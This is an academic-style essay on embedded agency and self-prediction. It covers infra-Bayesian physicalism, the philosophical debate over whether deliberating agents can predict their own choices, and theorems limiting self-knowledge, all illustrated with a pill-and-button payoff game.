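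The agent must also settle which runs of its program to treat as its own decisions. Kosoy and Appel count a run only if the world has also run the program at every earlier point in the history. Otherwise the agent would have to treat the decisions of copies started up with false memories as its own, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Sleep doesn't disqualify later runs, because no actions or percepts go missing from the history.

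A pill that overrides the agent's decisions might cause a problem for this approach, because the rule also excludes runs in which the agent remembers doing something it wouldn't have done, as Kosoy explained to Filan. After one overridden round, a record of the executed presses reads "pill, 1, wrong, 0", although the program would have returned "right". On a strict reading, the agent's plan then leaves out the later rounds, which are when a swap pill would make good decisions most valuable. Kosoy and Appel call this part of their definition tentative.

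A stranger consequence is that the agent can't usefully prefer that a program not run. It plans for the worst case, and it can never be sure that a given program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal another program running. Its preferences must therefore obey what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs never makes things worse. A selfish agent of this kind could not prefer oblivion to a drugged state, however agonising. Kosoy has since called the principle's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

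The published mathematics covers only finite sets of programs and physical states, and doesn't yet include proofs that such an agent would learn well. Kosoy and Appel checked that, under certain conditions, their calculations agree with a dualistic agent's when the world really has a boundary around the agent. They found no obvious physicalist version of AIXI, because the agent must be a program that the world could run and AIXI is uncomputable.

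### Whether a drugged brain runs the same program

There is no agreed account of when a physical thing runs a given program. Suppose a calculator shows 7335 for 6288 + 1048. It might be adding badly, or it might be correctly computing a different function, such as "add the numbers and subtract 1". Testing more sums would rule out some functions, but if the fault is regular enough, some function will still match it perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two calculators must agree insofar as they make no errors, but what counts as an error depends on which function the calculator is supposed to compute, and the wiring alone doesn't determine that.

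A mildly drugged brain raises the same question. If a drug overrides the agent in 1% of rounds, one could say that the brain runs the sober program with occasional faults, or that it runs, without fault, a program with a small random element. Kosoy and Appel's test doesn't require choosing between these descriptions. The overlap for the sober program is 0.01, so the world runs it with a probability of at least 0.99, and the same brain may also count as running the other program. The test also applies to one input at a time, so if a drug impaired only hard decisions, the brain would still run the sober program on easy ones.

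A drawback of the test is that its answer depends on a hypothesis about how the world would differ if the program returned something else. If a hypothesis asserts a fact about a program, then under the theory, that fact counts as physically present in the world. This seems to describe only what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent who has learned the fact is itself part of the world, so the fact is present there. They leave open whether different agents would have to agree about which programs are running.

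The test also cannot count copies of an agent. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine two servers running the same AI in different rooms, then side by side, then a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. Nobody can say at what point the two copies become one. Kosoy concludes that, for any given history, the world either runs the program or does not, and that the number of copies has no meaning.

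For the pill, the choice of program matters more than the count. "Press right when sober, and press wrong nine times in ten after the pill" is also a program, and a drugged brain runs it correctly. If the agent identifies itself with whatever program its brain runs in every state, and imagines that program returning "right" after the pill, then it imagines pressing right five times, and the pill is worth 6 again. The agent values the pill at 1.5 only if it identifies itself with the sober procedure and treats the drug as something that stops that procedure from controlling the hand. Neither functional decision theory nor infra-Bayesian physicalism gives a rule for choosing which program the agent should identify with. Learning also changes the brain physically, so an agent that excluded every physical change from itself would have to exclude what it had learned.

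Orseau and Ring's ranking reaches 1.5 without settling whether the bits on the tape still amount to the same agent, because it follows those bits either way. An agent that does its own reasoning may not even know whether it is still the same agent. Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent knows its source code, and they list uncertainty about the code among the problems still to solve. A person who suspects that someone has drugged her coffee has that uncertainty.

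## The view that choosing excludes predicting the same choice, and its critics

A person who suspects that someone has drugged her coffee still has to press one of the two buttons. The theories in the previous sections would help her by extending her model of herself to cover her hand, her past presses or the program her brain runs. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that while she is choosing, she should have no option-credence, meaning no probability that she will take one of the options she is choosing between. On their view, this is part of choosing and not a flaw in her model, so even perfect knowledge of pharmacology wouldn't change it.

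In 1977 Spohn defended the view that choosing excludes predicting the same choice, and Levi later gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent never gives any of her options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Many philosophers accept something like this, since it seems pointless to deliberate about pressing a button one is certain not to press. On the strong thesis, she gives her options no probabilities at all. Spohn and Levi hold the strong thesis, and most of the argument is about it.

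### Which choices the thesis covers

The thesis covers only the choice an agent is making now. Levi holds that she can predict her later choices as she would another person's. Before taking the pill, a player can therefore forecast that she will press right in one drugged round in ten. An hour later, when she is drugged and at the panel, the press is her present choice, and she has to set that forecast aside.

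The ban also spreads to anything that depends on the present choice. Let *E* be a right press in the first round, and suppose the player is still deciding whether to take the pill. If she had an overall probability for *E*, she could work out a probability for taking the pill:

$$P(\text{pill}) = \frac{P(E) - P(E \mid \text{no pill})}{P(E \mid \text{pill}) - P(E \mid \text{no pill})}$$

If the probability of *E* is 0.1 after the pill, 1 without it, and 0.55 overall, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that she takes the pill. So she can't assign *E* the overall probability of 0.55 either. She can still have the two conditional probabilities, which are all she needs to value the pill at 1.5, so the thesis causes her no difficulty in the original pill game.

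Frederic Schick extends the weak thesis to future choices, because a person can agonise about them in advance. Rabinowicz objects that this would make ordinary planning impossible. In his example, a player can take a certain payoff of 9 at once or play on for a possible 10, which he gets only if he makes the right choice at the last move. The player has no reason to play on unless he can expect to choose correctly. Spohn seems to have considered a similar extension in 1978, but by 1999 he allowed agents to assign probabilities to their future actions.

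### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi both treat credences as guides to action, which show up in the bets a person would accept. An onlooker who thinks there is a 90% chance that the player will press wrong should be equally willing to buy or sell a bet priced at 9 that pays 10 if she does. The onlooker's betting rate is the price divided by the payout, here 0.9.

In Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument, someone offers the player herself a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she presses the wrong button. Buying the bet and pressing wrong gains her 5, which is more than the 1 she would get for pressing right, so she does that. If the bet costs 1 and pays 1.5, she can gain only 0.5 from it, so she declines and presses right. The ratio of cost to payout is two thirds in both cases. She would even buy a bet that costs 12 and pays 14, which is worse value, because a gain of 2 is still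 more than 1. Her decision to buy depends on the gain and not on the ratio, so the bets she accepts can't measure a belief she held beforehand.

The same thing happens in the system of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief through choices between gambles. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that a gamble on whether the agent will accept another gamble merely adds a prize for accepting it. Her response may reveal which prize she prefers, but not how likely she thought she was to accept. Ramsey seems to have seen this, since he wrote that people can ask of a future action, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating themselves from their future selves.

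Rabinowicz finds a weakness in Spohn's version, which assumes that a player who has bet on the wrong button is certain that she will press it. Buying a bet is not the same as deciding to press the button. She could be certain of pressing it only if she were certain of acting rationally, but then she would give her irrational options a probability of 0, which the weak thesis forbids.

The argument still works if she only thinks the bet would make a wrong press more likely, because the offer then changes the credence it was meant to measure. But a bet offered today on a press tomorrow has the same problem, and almost everyone wants to allow credences about tomorrow. For tomorrow's press, we can avoid the problem by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she accepts it, so it can't affect her choice. This doesn't work for a press she is choosing now, because she has no time to forget.

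Rabinowicz accepts the argument up to this point but draws a different conclusion. In his view, it shows that betting rates sometimes fail to measure credences, just as a thermometer that warms the water fails to measure the water's original temperature. That leaves open whether the credences exist.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The player commits herself to a price before she knows whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. She has no idea which is more likely, so the commitment gives her no reason to favour either button. Suppose her credence in a wrong press is 0.9 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 9, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. At a price of 8, she expects to gain 1 if she buys and lose 1 if she sells. If she judges the commitment by the worse of these two expected results, she accepts it only at 9, which reveals her credence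 of 0.9. Rabinowicz admits that hardly anyone is so completely uncertain, and that she would refuse the commitment under other rules for choosing under uncertainty.

### Levi's argument from the point of choosing

Levi's own argument treats the bet and the press as one decision. A player who is offered a bet on the right button has four options, since she can take or refuse the bet and press either button. If the bet pays 10, taking it and pressing right is at least as good as any other option at any price up to 10, because the bet is then sure to pay. Her betting rate for pressing right is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will press right. By the weak thesis, pressing wrong is then no longer one of her options. Principles of rational choice would therefore never rule anything out, because anything they might rule out would already have stopped being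 an option.

Rabinowicz replies that a person can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, a player who doubts that she will press right shouldn't pay 10 for a chance to win 10. A drugged player who pressed right one time in ten would lose 9 on average.

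Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that these doubts belong to a different situation. In his example, taking the bet and pressing right is a single option, and something counts as an option only if the agent is sure she will carry it out once she chooses it. If she isn't sure, she lacks control over the press. She may predict it as she would predict the weather, but she is not deliberating about it. Rabinowicz had also suggested that when two options tie for best, the argument would give each a probability of 1, which is absurd. Levi agrees that this would be absurd but denies that it follows. In his view, only the bet that she will take one or the other has a rate of 1.

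Levi also states his conclusion more cautiously than his slogan suggests. He thinks a deliberator could have option-credences without being incoherent, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", because she couldn't use them to work out the value of her options without making the principles of choice empty.

Spohn had already made a simpler argument of this kind. He argued that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is, so the probabilities of acts play no role in a decision. Rabinowicz replies that if someone had good evidence yesterday for a forecast of her choice, it is odd for her to discard the forecast today merely because she doesn't need it. He adds that her credences about which option she will choose can help her divide her attention, since an unattractive option that she will almost certainly reject isn't worth much thought.

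His third reply is that they explain why some deliberations never settle. In a well-known example, a man wants to avoid Death, who is waiting in one of two cities and is good at predicting where people go. As the man leans towards the first city, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and therefore that Death is there. So he leans towards the second, and the same thing happens. Spohn commented that the second and third replies turn decision theory into a theory of how deliberation unfolds, which it was never meant to be.

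The self-predicting agents described earlier partly support Spohn's view. Their forecast of the present action plays no part in choosing it and is useful only afterwards, when they learn from what they did.

Levi thinks the dispute matters a great deal to decision theory. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of a percept *e* given an action *a*, which is usually defined by dividing by the probability of *a*. This definition fails if *a* has no probability. Rabinowicz proposes letting an agent have the conditional probability without the unconditional one. Levi accepts versions of decision theory that do this, but he thinks the thesis rules out the best-known version of evidential decision theory, as well as causal decision theory wherever the two conflict. He and Rabinowicz agree that the thesis may cause trouble in game theory, where some results assume that players assign probabilities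 to every combination of moves, including their own.

### Looking through the question

Another defence of the thesis, in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019; DARC is a nickname for the thesis), doesn't depend on bets. It starts from how people answer questions about their own beliefs. If someone asks a woman whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she searches her memory, but if they ask whether she believes it is raining now, she considers the weather. Philosophers call the second pattern transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the weather itself.

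Richard Moran holds that for someone who is still choosing, the question "What am I going to do now?" becomes the question of what to do, which she answers by weighing reasons. She comes to know what she is going to do by deciding, while an onlooker has to learn it from evidence.

Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. After his predictions have been wrong for a week, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. Since he is still making up his mind, the second question just repeats the first.

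The guest may be unable to answer both questions for a more ordinary reason: deciding might take up the attention he needs to predict his choice. Liu and Price describe a robot with a similar limit. It makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin, so it can't assess evidence about the toss while the processor is in the air. If the guest's limit is of this kind, a phone that knew his habits could make the prediction for him. Moran's point is meant to hold even then, because the phone doesn't share responsibility for the decision and so isn't part of the person who decides.

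This defence depends heavily on one meaning of the word "agent", as Liu and Price acknowledge. If the guest and his phone count as a single extended agent, that agent has option-credences and the thesis is false of it. A self-predicting agent seems to be built much like this extended agent. Its joint model can assign probability 0.9 to a wrong press while its scoring rule compares the buttons, and it isn't obvious why the model should count as a separate device, like the guest's phone, rather than as part of the agent.

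The philosopher Jenann Ismael says the difficulty comes from prediction itself. A system that acts in the domain it represents interferes with its own predictions, because they can affect what it does. A player who predicts that she will make a wrong press may take more care as a result, and the prediction is then out of date. A new prediction may affect her too. Liu and Price report that Ismael calls choices epistemic "wild cards" and traces a similar point about unstable predictions to Jonathan Bennett.

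Self-prediction is harder when a forecast affects the choice it predicts, but it is not always impossible, because some forecasts remain correct after the agent reacts to them. If the player forecasts a 0.9 chance of a wrong press, she may take more care and lower the chance to 0.6. A forecast somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 might then be correct even after she has taken it into account. Reflective oracles give consistent forecasts of this kind for idealised agents.

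### Beliefs that make themselves true

Ismael thinks of a decision as a belief that makes itself true, and calls the result a "degenerate" kind of knowledge. The decision theorist James Joyce had developed a similar idea in 2002, in reply to Levi. On Joyce's account, an agent who sees an act as under her control believes that deciding on it would bring it about, so all her evidence about the act comes through evidence about her decision. Under the right conditions, having a belief about her decision makes that belief true.

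As Liu and Price describe Joyce's view, the player becomes more confident that she will decide on the right button as she sees that it pays more. Each increase in her confidence is also evidence that she will decide on it, so this isn't wishful thinking. When she is certain, she has decided. Until then, she may ignore any evidence she had about what she was likely to do, a principle Joyce calls evidential autonomy.

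Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to press wrong, so I should press wrong" is always a mistake, and this is the reasoning Levi most wants to prevent. Joyce prevents it by leaving an act's probability out of the calculation of its value, so the agent can still assign the act a probability.

Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, while Levi and Ramsey reserve "belief" and "prediction" for states that answer to evidence in the ordinary way. Liu and Price also question whether self-fulfilment can explain evidential autonomy. They imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever statement lands face up is true because it landed that way, but this doesn't entitle anyone to ignore earlier evidence that the coin is biased. Liu and Price think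 transparency explains the autonomy, because a person who is deciding is no longer asking what the evidence suggests she will do.

Some researchers in agent foundations go further than Joyce and do without a separate list of actions. Their agent starts with a function *b*, which takes any credence *p* it might adopt and returns the probability that would then be correct. The agent may adopt a credence only if it would come true, and among those it picks the one with the highest expected utility:

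$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p\,:\,b(p)=p} \mathbb{E}_{p}[U]$$

In the pill game, let *p* be the agent's credence that it will press right, and suppose its hand presses right whenever *p* is above one half. The theory normally requires *b* to change smoothly, which guarantees that at least one suitable credence exists, but a sudden jump keeps the arithmetic simple. When the agent is sober, a credence of 1 makes it press right and a credence of 0 makes it press wrong, so either credence would prove accurate. The agent picks 1 because pressing right has the higher payoff.

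An override pill causes trouble here because the agent's own machinery now controls the hand in only one round in ten. In that round, the hand presses the correct button only if the agent's credence that it will do so is above one half. Any such credence is inaccurate, since the probability of a correct press is then only 0.1. The only accurate credence is 0, but an agent that adopts it presses the wrong button every time and loses even the one round in ten it could have won. If the hand responded to any credence above 0.05, a credence of 0.1 would also be accurate, and the agent would pick it. The trouble arises because the same number both forecasts the press and causes it.

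### Credences that disappear

Joyce keeps credences about which option an agent will choose, but gives them a special status. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, sees no problem with ordinary credences about one's options, and argues that the case for thinking that choosing excludes prediction fails. He reasons that people deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty, so the natural starting point is that they may have probabilities for their options.

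He considers someone who assigns a probability of one half to choosing red wine that evening. According to the strong thesis, she loses this credence when she begins to deliberate and has a credence again once she has chosen. Bayesians hold that people should change their credences only in response to evidence, but she had no evidence that justified dropping the one half.

Liu and Price reply that anyone who takes time to think has gaps of this kind. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She has since learned something important and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure. The comparison isn't perfect, since Marple is responding to new evidence and the diner may not be. Liu and Price admit this difference and use transparency to explain it.

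Comparisons of how likely the options are seem harder to dismiss. While still deliberating, the diner can surely judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Or suppose that an academic is choosing between two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. Hájek finds it natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there, even though she hasn't decided. Supporters of the thesis can partly answer this, because Liu and Price allow credences that come from earlier, tentative deliberation, and the academic's new credence might just reflect which way she is leaning. But supporters who answer this way give up much of the strong thesis.

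Hájek also points out that the gaps in an agent's credences extend beyond the agent's own choices. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On this view, he can't have a credence that she will worry, because it would fix his credence in going. Liu and Price accept this, since Marple's belief that the butler will strike again is also unsettled until she finishes thinking.

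Hájek's example of an unidentified agent is the closest to the pill case. In a version with pills, the player reads the chart of an unnamed patient who took the drug an hour ago, and gives the patient a 0.9 chance of pressing the wrong button. She then learns that she is the patient. On the strong thesis, she no longer has any credence about the press once she starts to deliberate about it. Hájek finds this odd, especially as people usually know more about their own minds than onlookers do. Liu and Price reply that she can now find out what she will do by deciding, and that doing so prevents her from using the chart to predict it. This may explain why she stops consulting the chart, but it gives no reason to think the chart has become less accurate. If the drug works by impairing her decisions, the chart may well be the better guide to what she will do.

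### Resolutions that usually fail

Hájek's examples are easy choices, such as which wine to order. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks he has missed the problem with hard actions that makes the thesis attractive. Someone is considering training for a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will stick to the training, she goes against her evidence. If she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova sees the same problem for women who are deciding whether to pursue philosophy and know that women leave the field at higher rates than men.

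She compares the marathon case with one in which the runner would certainly do the training but must win a place in a lottery, with the same 30% chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. The runners themselves should treat the two figures differently, because the first can decide to keep training, while the second has no control over the lottery. If the first runner treats her own persistence as a lottery, she makes a factual mistake and may also bring about her failure.

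But the runner shouldn't ignore the 30% either. A smoker who knows how rarely people manage to quit can arrange support and avoid trying at a stressful time. Vavova therefore proposes that deliberation complicates prediction without excluding it. She sketches two ways to make this precise. The runner might accept that the chance of failure is 70% and still be less than 70% confident that she will fail, which would break the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or the runner might treat the figure as weaker evidence in her own case than in the lottery. Vavova says she doesn't work out the details of either.

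The pill could resemble either of Vavova's cases. A drug that jerks the hand towards the wrong button is like the lottery. A drug that makes people choose the wrong button is harder to classify, because they still make the choice, but someone might attribute it to the drug. Vavova mentions addiction as a complicating factor but doesn't discuss it further.

### When the player has already taken the pill

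Suppose the player took the pill an hour ago, and nine in ten people in her state press the wrong button. The view's supporters and critics disagree about what she should believe while she is choosing, but none of them says she should press the wrong button because she probably will.

Levi thinks this depends on whether she controls the press. If she does, she should have no credence about it, however good the statistics are, and she should press right because that pays 1 instead of 0. She can still believe that nine in ten other people press wrong. If the drug has taken the press out of her control, she may assign a probability of 0.9 to a wrong press, but then she has nothing to deliberate about. If the drug affects only her hand, she still chooses what to try, and she may have a credence about whether the attempt will succeed.

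Levi's answer works less well for a drug that acts on the deliberation itself. The player must know whether she is in control before she can tell whether she may use the 0.9, but the 0.9 is some of her best evidence about whether she is in control.

On Liu and Price's view, she should focus on what each button pays while she deliberates. Her phone can still display 0.9, and she can read it if she stops deliberating and considers herself as an onlooker would.

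On Joyce's view, a player might begin with a low credence that she will decide on the right button and become nearly certain of it as she compares the payoffs. But if the drug corrupts the comparison, nine players in ten become just as certain that they will decide on the wrong button, and their beliefs come true too. A self-fulfilling belief can therefore be accurate even when the choice is bad. Most players might instead become certain of the right button and then press the wrong one. In that case their beliefs are not self-fulfilling, and Joyce's permission to ignore the evidence no longer applies, because he limits it to acts that the agent sees as depending only on her decision.

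Rabinowicz and Hájek let the player start with a probability of 0.9 that she will press the wrong button and revise it as she learns which way she is leaning. Rabinowicz's suggestion that improbable options deserve less thought would be poor advice here, because the improbable option is the good one, although he was mainly thinking of options that already look unattractive. Vavova's approach fits the case better. It lets the player treat the 0.9 as a sign that pressing the correct button is hard in her state, and so slow down, check the label on the button or ask for help.

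Her beliefs can affect what she earns if help is available. Suppose a sober friend will press the right button for her and keep half the reward. If she treats pressing right, pressing wrong and asking the friend as three present options, they are worth 1, 0 and 0.5, so she tries to press the right button herself. An option-credence wouldn't change these values, because Joyce also keeps it out of the calculation. But if she first decides whether to keep the panel, and only afterwards which button to press, the press is a later choice, which even Levi lets her predict. Keeping the panel is then worth 0.1, so she asks her friend.

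Levi accepts that a decision taken in steps can differ from the same decision taken all at once, and regards this as a consequence of the thesis. The critics can add a reason for taking the decision in steps. A player who may take the 0.9 into account while choosing can see that she is in no state to choose, stop, and hand over the panel, whereas a player who has to set the figure aside must have thought of handing it over before she began.

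## Whether any agent can have a complete and correct model of itself

A player deciding whether to hand over the panel needs some model of her own condition, and critics fault AIXI for lacking one. The anonymous specialist who defended AIXI suspected that no agent can fully understand itself, and guessed that a proof might come from Kurt Gödel's work in logic. Philosophers and physicists have argued for limits of this kind since 1950, and some have proved theorems. If the limits apply to every agent, AIXI's lack of a self-model may be a normal result of being part of the world rather than a design fault.

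The answer depends largely on which of three things the agent is trying to do, because it can do one perfectly and still be unable to do another. It might want to describe its own mechanism, which in the pill game means accurately describing its circuits or brain and what the drug does to them. It might want to predict its own output, the button it will press. Or it might want to predict that output while it is free to act on the prediction, like a player who reads "you will press wrong" just before she presses.

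### Describing one's own mechanism

It can seem that no program could contain its own complete text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. The mathematician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that this is a mistake. Take any computable procedure *g* that works on the text of a program and an input *x*. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program *e* does to *x* exactly what *g* would do if someone handed it the text of *e*:

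$$\varphi_e(x) = g(e,x)$$

Here $\varphi_e(x)$ is the output of program *e* on input *x*. In practice, a programmer can put the step "get my own source code" into any program.

One way to do this is to write the program in two halves. The first half only stores the text of the second, which contains all the working instructions. When the program runs, the second half reads the stored text, reconstructs the first half from it, and joins the two. Because the program uses the same text both as instructions and as data, it doesn't need an endless series of copies.

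An embedded agent can therefore have an exact description of its own code, and can work out which lines would change under a patch that acts like the pill. AIXItl's running time keeps it out of its own hypothesis class, but a program can contain its own code without having time to simulate itself.

An agent's code mostly stays the same, but its full physical state changes from moment to moment, and that state includes the memory that stores its self-description. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether or not they change at random.

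Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to record what state it is in. It has 1,024 possible states but only 16 possible records, so 64 states share each record, and the machine can't tell from the record which of them it is in. With a 9-bit record, two states would still share each record. Infinite memory wouldn't solve the problem either. As *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) puts Breuer's theorem, if two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't distinguish them. The argument needs only one such pair, so it doesn't depend on how many states there are.

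But the machine could use one of its four bits to record whether it is drugged or sober. Each record would still cover 64 states, either all drugged or all sober. Breuer's theorem guarantees that the machine will confuse some states, but not that it will confuse drugged states with sober ones. An outside device could read the six bits that the record leaves out.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) finds that a device with a finite list of questions, however long, can't ask everything about its own questions and answers. Suppose a device can ask 1,000 different questions and can answer yes or no to each. It can then be in 2,000 different conditions, such as asking question 12 and answering no. To ask about each condition whether it is in that one, the device would need 2,000 questions, but it has only 1,000.

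### Predicting one's own output

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a physical machine can't fully predict its own future. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) find three arguments in his work. According to two of them, a machine lacks the capacity to describe its own act of describing or to hold enough information about itself. The third relies on Gödel's proof that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can't prove its own consistency. Popper argued that a machine couldn't predict whether, at some later time, it would be able to say if all its information was consistent.

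Rummens and Cuypers reply that nobody has to build a machine that tries to answer questions of pure mathematics. A better machine could print an error message whenever it met one, and it could easily predict that message. They think Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments weren't fully convincing.

The recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text. Suppose a program uses that text to simulate itself, determines which button it will press, and then presses the other one. If the simulation finished, the program would press a different button from the one it presses, which is a contradiction. So the simulation never finishes, and the program never presses a button. The program has a perfect description of its own mechanism but never gets a prediction of its output, and running it on a faster computer wouldn't change this.

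Wolpert reaches a more general result by ignoring how a device computes. He considers every possible history of the universe. In each history, a device has a setup *X*, which is how someone has configured it, and a conclusion *Y*, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device *infers* a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct conclusion. The definition doesn't mention time, so it covers prediction, observation and memory.

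No device can infer its own conclusion. If someone asks it "is your answer no?", then "yes" is wrong, and so is "no".

The same trick limits pairs of devices. Suppose an agent and a monitor each try to infer the other's conclusion, and write $Y_1$ for the monitor's conclusion and $Y_2$ for the agent's. If the monitor can infer the agent's conclusion, it has a setup in which it always answers "is the agent's conclusion yes?" correctly. With that setup, $Y_1 = Y_2$. If the agent can infer the monitor's conclusion, it has a setup in which it always answers "is the monitor's conclusion no?" correctly, and then $Y_2 = -Y_1$. Wolpert assumes that the devices are independent, in the sense that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Some possible history therefore contains both of these setups, and in that history

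$$Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$$

Neither +1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so at least one of the devices can't infer the other. That is the whole proof.

Wolpert's result assumes nothing about the laws of physics or the speed of the devices. He notes that a device can fail even if its programmers type in the correct answer beforehand, because nothing guarantees that its conclusion will match that answer. He takes such results to show that, in a limited sense, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future without error.

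Under the theorem, the monitor may still be able to infer everything the agent concludes, as long as the agent can't infer everything the monitor concludes. Two devices whose setups depend on each other can sometimes infer each other. For any single quantity, however complicated, some possible device infers it. Wolpert also considers a stricter relation, *strong inference*, in which one device can force the other into any chosen setup and still answer correctly about the other's conclusion. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates his result that no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent.

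Wolpert also gives a limit for devices that are only sometimes right. On his accuracy scale, 1 means always correct and 0 means as accurate as a fair coin toss. If two devices each have two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies at inferring each other can't exceed ¼. Both can reach ½, for example, if each answers one of the two questions perfectly and the other at random.

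This bound doesn't apply to a sober agent that forecasts its drugged presses, because the presses aren't forecasts about the agent. If the agent always forecasts a wrong press, it is correct in 90% of drugged rounds and mistaken in 10%, which is an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on Wolpert's scale.

### Predictions the agent can read

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that some predictions stop being correct once the person they describe believes them. Suppose a scientist examines the player's brain and calculates that she will press the wrong button. If he tells her, he changes her brain, so his calculation no longer describes it. MacKay held that a prediction of her choice is true only if it would hold whether or not she heard or believed it. He concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if physics determines everything she does.

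Rummens and Cuypers find this standard of truth implausible. Hearing a prediction is one of the causes of what the person does next, and few people would say that a statement about an event is true only if the event would have happened without its causes. Wolpert's objection is more practical. He reads MacKay as claiming that a prediction can't account for the effect of the person's learning it, and replies that engineers already account for such effects in adaptive control, where they design systems whose later behaviour depends on what the systems learn and include that dependence in their calculations.

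In a 1965 example by the philosopher Michael Scriven, a person wants to defy a prediction of what she will do but never hears it. She has the same information and calculating power as the predictor, so she works out the prediction herself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour contains an essential unpredictability.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both sides could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the defier will calculate, and the defier has to work out what the predictor will calculate. Suppose, to put made-up numbers on it, that each needs one second more than the other uses. If the predictor has *p* seconds and the defier has *d*, then

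$$p \ge d + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad d \ge p + 1$$

Scriven's argument needs the predictor and the defier to both have enough time at once. Either can beat a given opponent by being fast enough, but no pair of times is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson also distinguished this case from a more familiar one, in which somebody with limited information makes herself hard to predict by acting at random.

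Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven is good, but it doesn't cover every prediction. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to print its forecast, 0 or 1, at a definite time before the person chooses. She reads the forecast and chooses the other number. She has nothing to calculate, so the predictor's speed makes no difference. An agent that consults a forecast of its own choice is in much the same position, since it can read the forecast before it acts. Lewis and Richardson's reply works best for forecasts that the predictor keeps secret, and a deliberating agent can't easily keep a forecast secret from itself.

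The person's choice is still determined even when the forecast is printed. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difficulty by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the starting conditions fix what the predictor prints, *P*, and what the person does, *A*. A correct forecast also requires *P* = *A*, which makes three equations for two unknowns, and nothing guarantees that all three can hold. An imaginary observer outside the universe can always be right, because his forecast affects nothing inside it and adds a third unknown to match the three equations.

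Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct forecast. The person will then choose 1. The predictor can compute this in advance, as can anyone who understands the arrangement, but printing 1 on the slip would make the forecast false.

Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from similar arguments, claiming that because a physical agent cannot predict itself, scientific determinism contradicts itself and no omniscient predictor could exist even in principle. This doesn't follow if Rummens and Cuypers are right, because the outside observer's forecasts remain correct.

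### Forecasts that stay correct

Whether a forecast of someone's action stays correct after they read it depends on how they react. A reader who always does the opposite makes every definite forecast false, while one who always follows the forecast makes every forecast true. Rummens and Cuypers expect most forecasts that affect the action they describe to have no correct value. That seems too pessimistic if forecasts can be probabilities.

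Let *q* be the forecast probability of a wrong press, and let *f*(*q*) be the actual probability after the player has read the forecast. The forecast is correct if *f*(*q*) = *q*. If *f* has no sudden jumps, at least one correct forecast exists, because the difference *f*(*q*) − *q* is at least zero when *q* is 0 and at most zero when *q* is 1, so it must equal zero for some *q* from 0 to 1. Reflective oracles can deal with some jumps by randomising, as they do for the contrarian machine.

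Take the player who lowers her chance of a wrong press to 0.6 on reading a forecast of 0.9, and suppose that she would press wrong in 90% of rounds if she expected no wrong presses. If the effect grows steadily with the forecast, then

$$f(q) = 0.9 - \frac{q}{3}$$

and the correct forecast is 0.675. She can read that figure, react to it, and still make wrong presses in 67.5% of rounds. Taking the pill is then worth 1 + 5 × 0.325 = 2.625, which is more than 1.5 but well below the 5 she gets by refusing.

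Forecasting is even easier with the override pill. However the player reacts to a forecast, her chance of a wrong press stays between 0.9 and 1, so the pill is worth between 1 and 1.5 to her. MacKay's and Scriven's arguments apply only to a person who can respond to what she learns, and a drug that takes away this ability makes her more predictable, even to herself.

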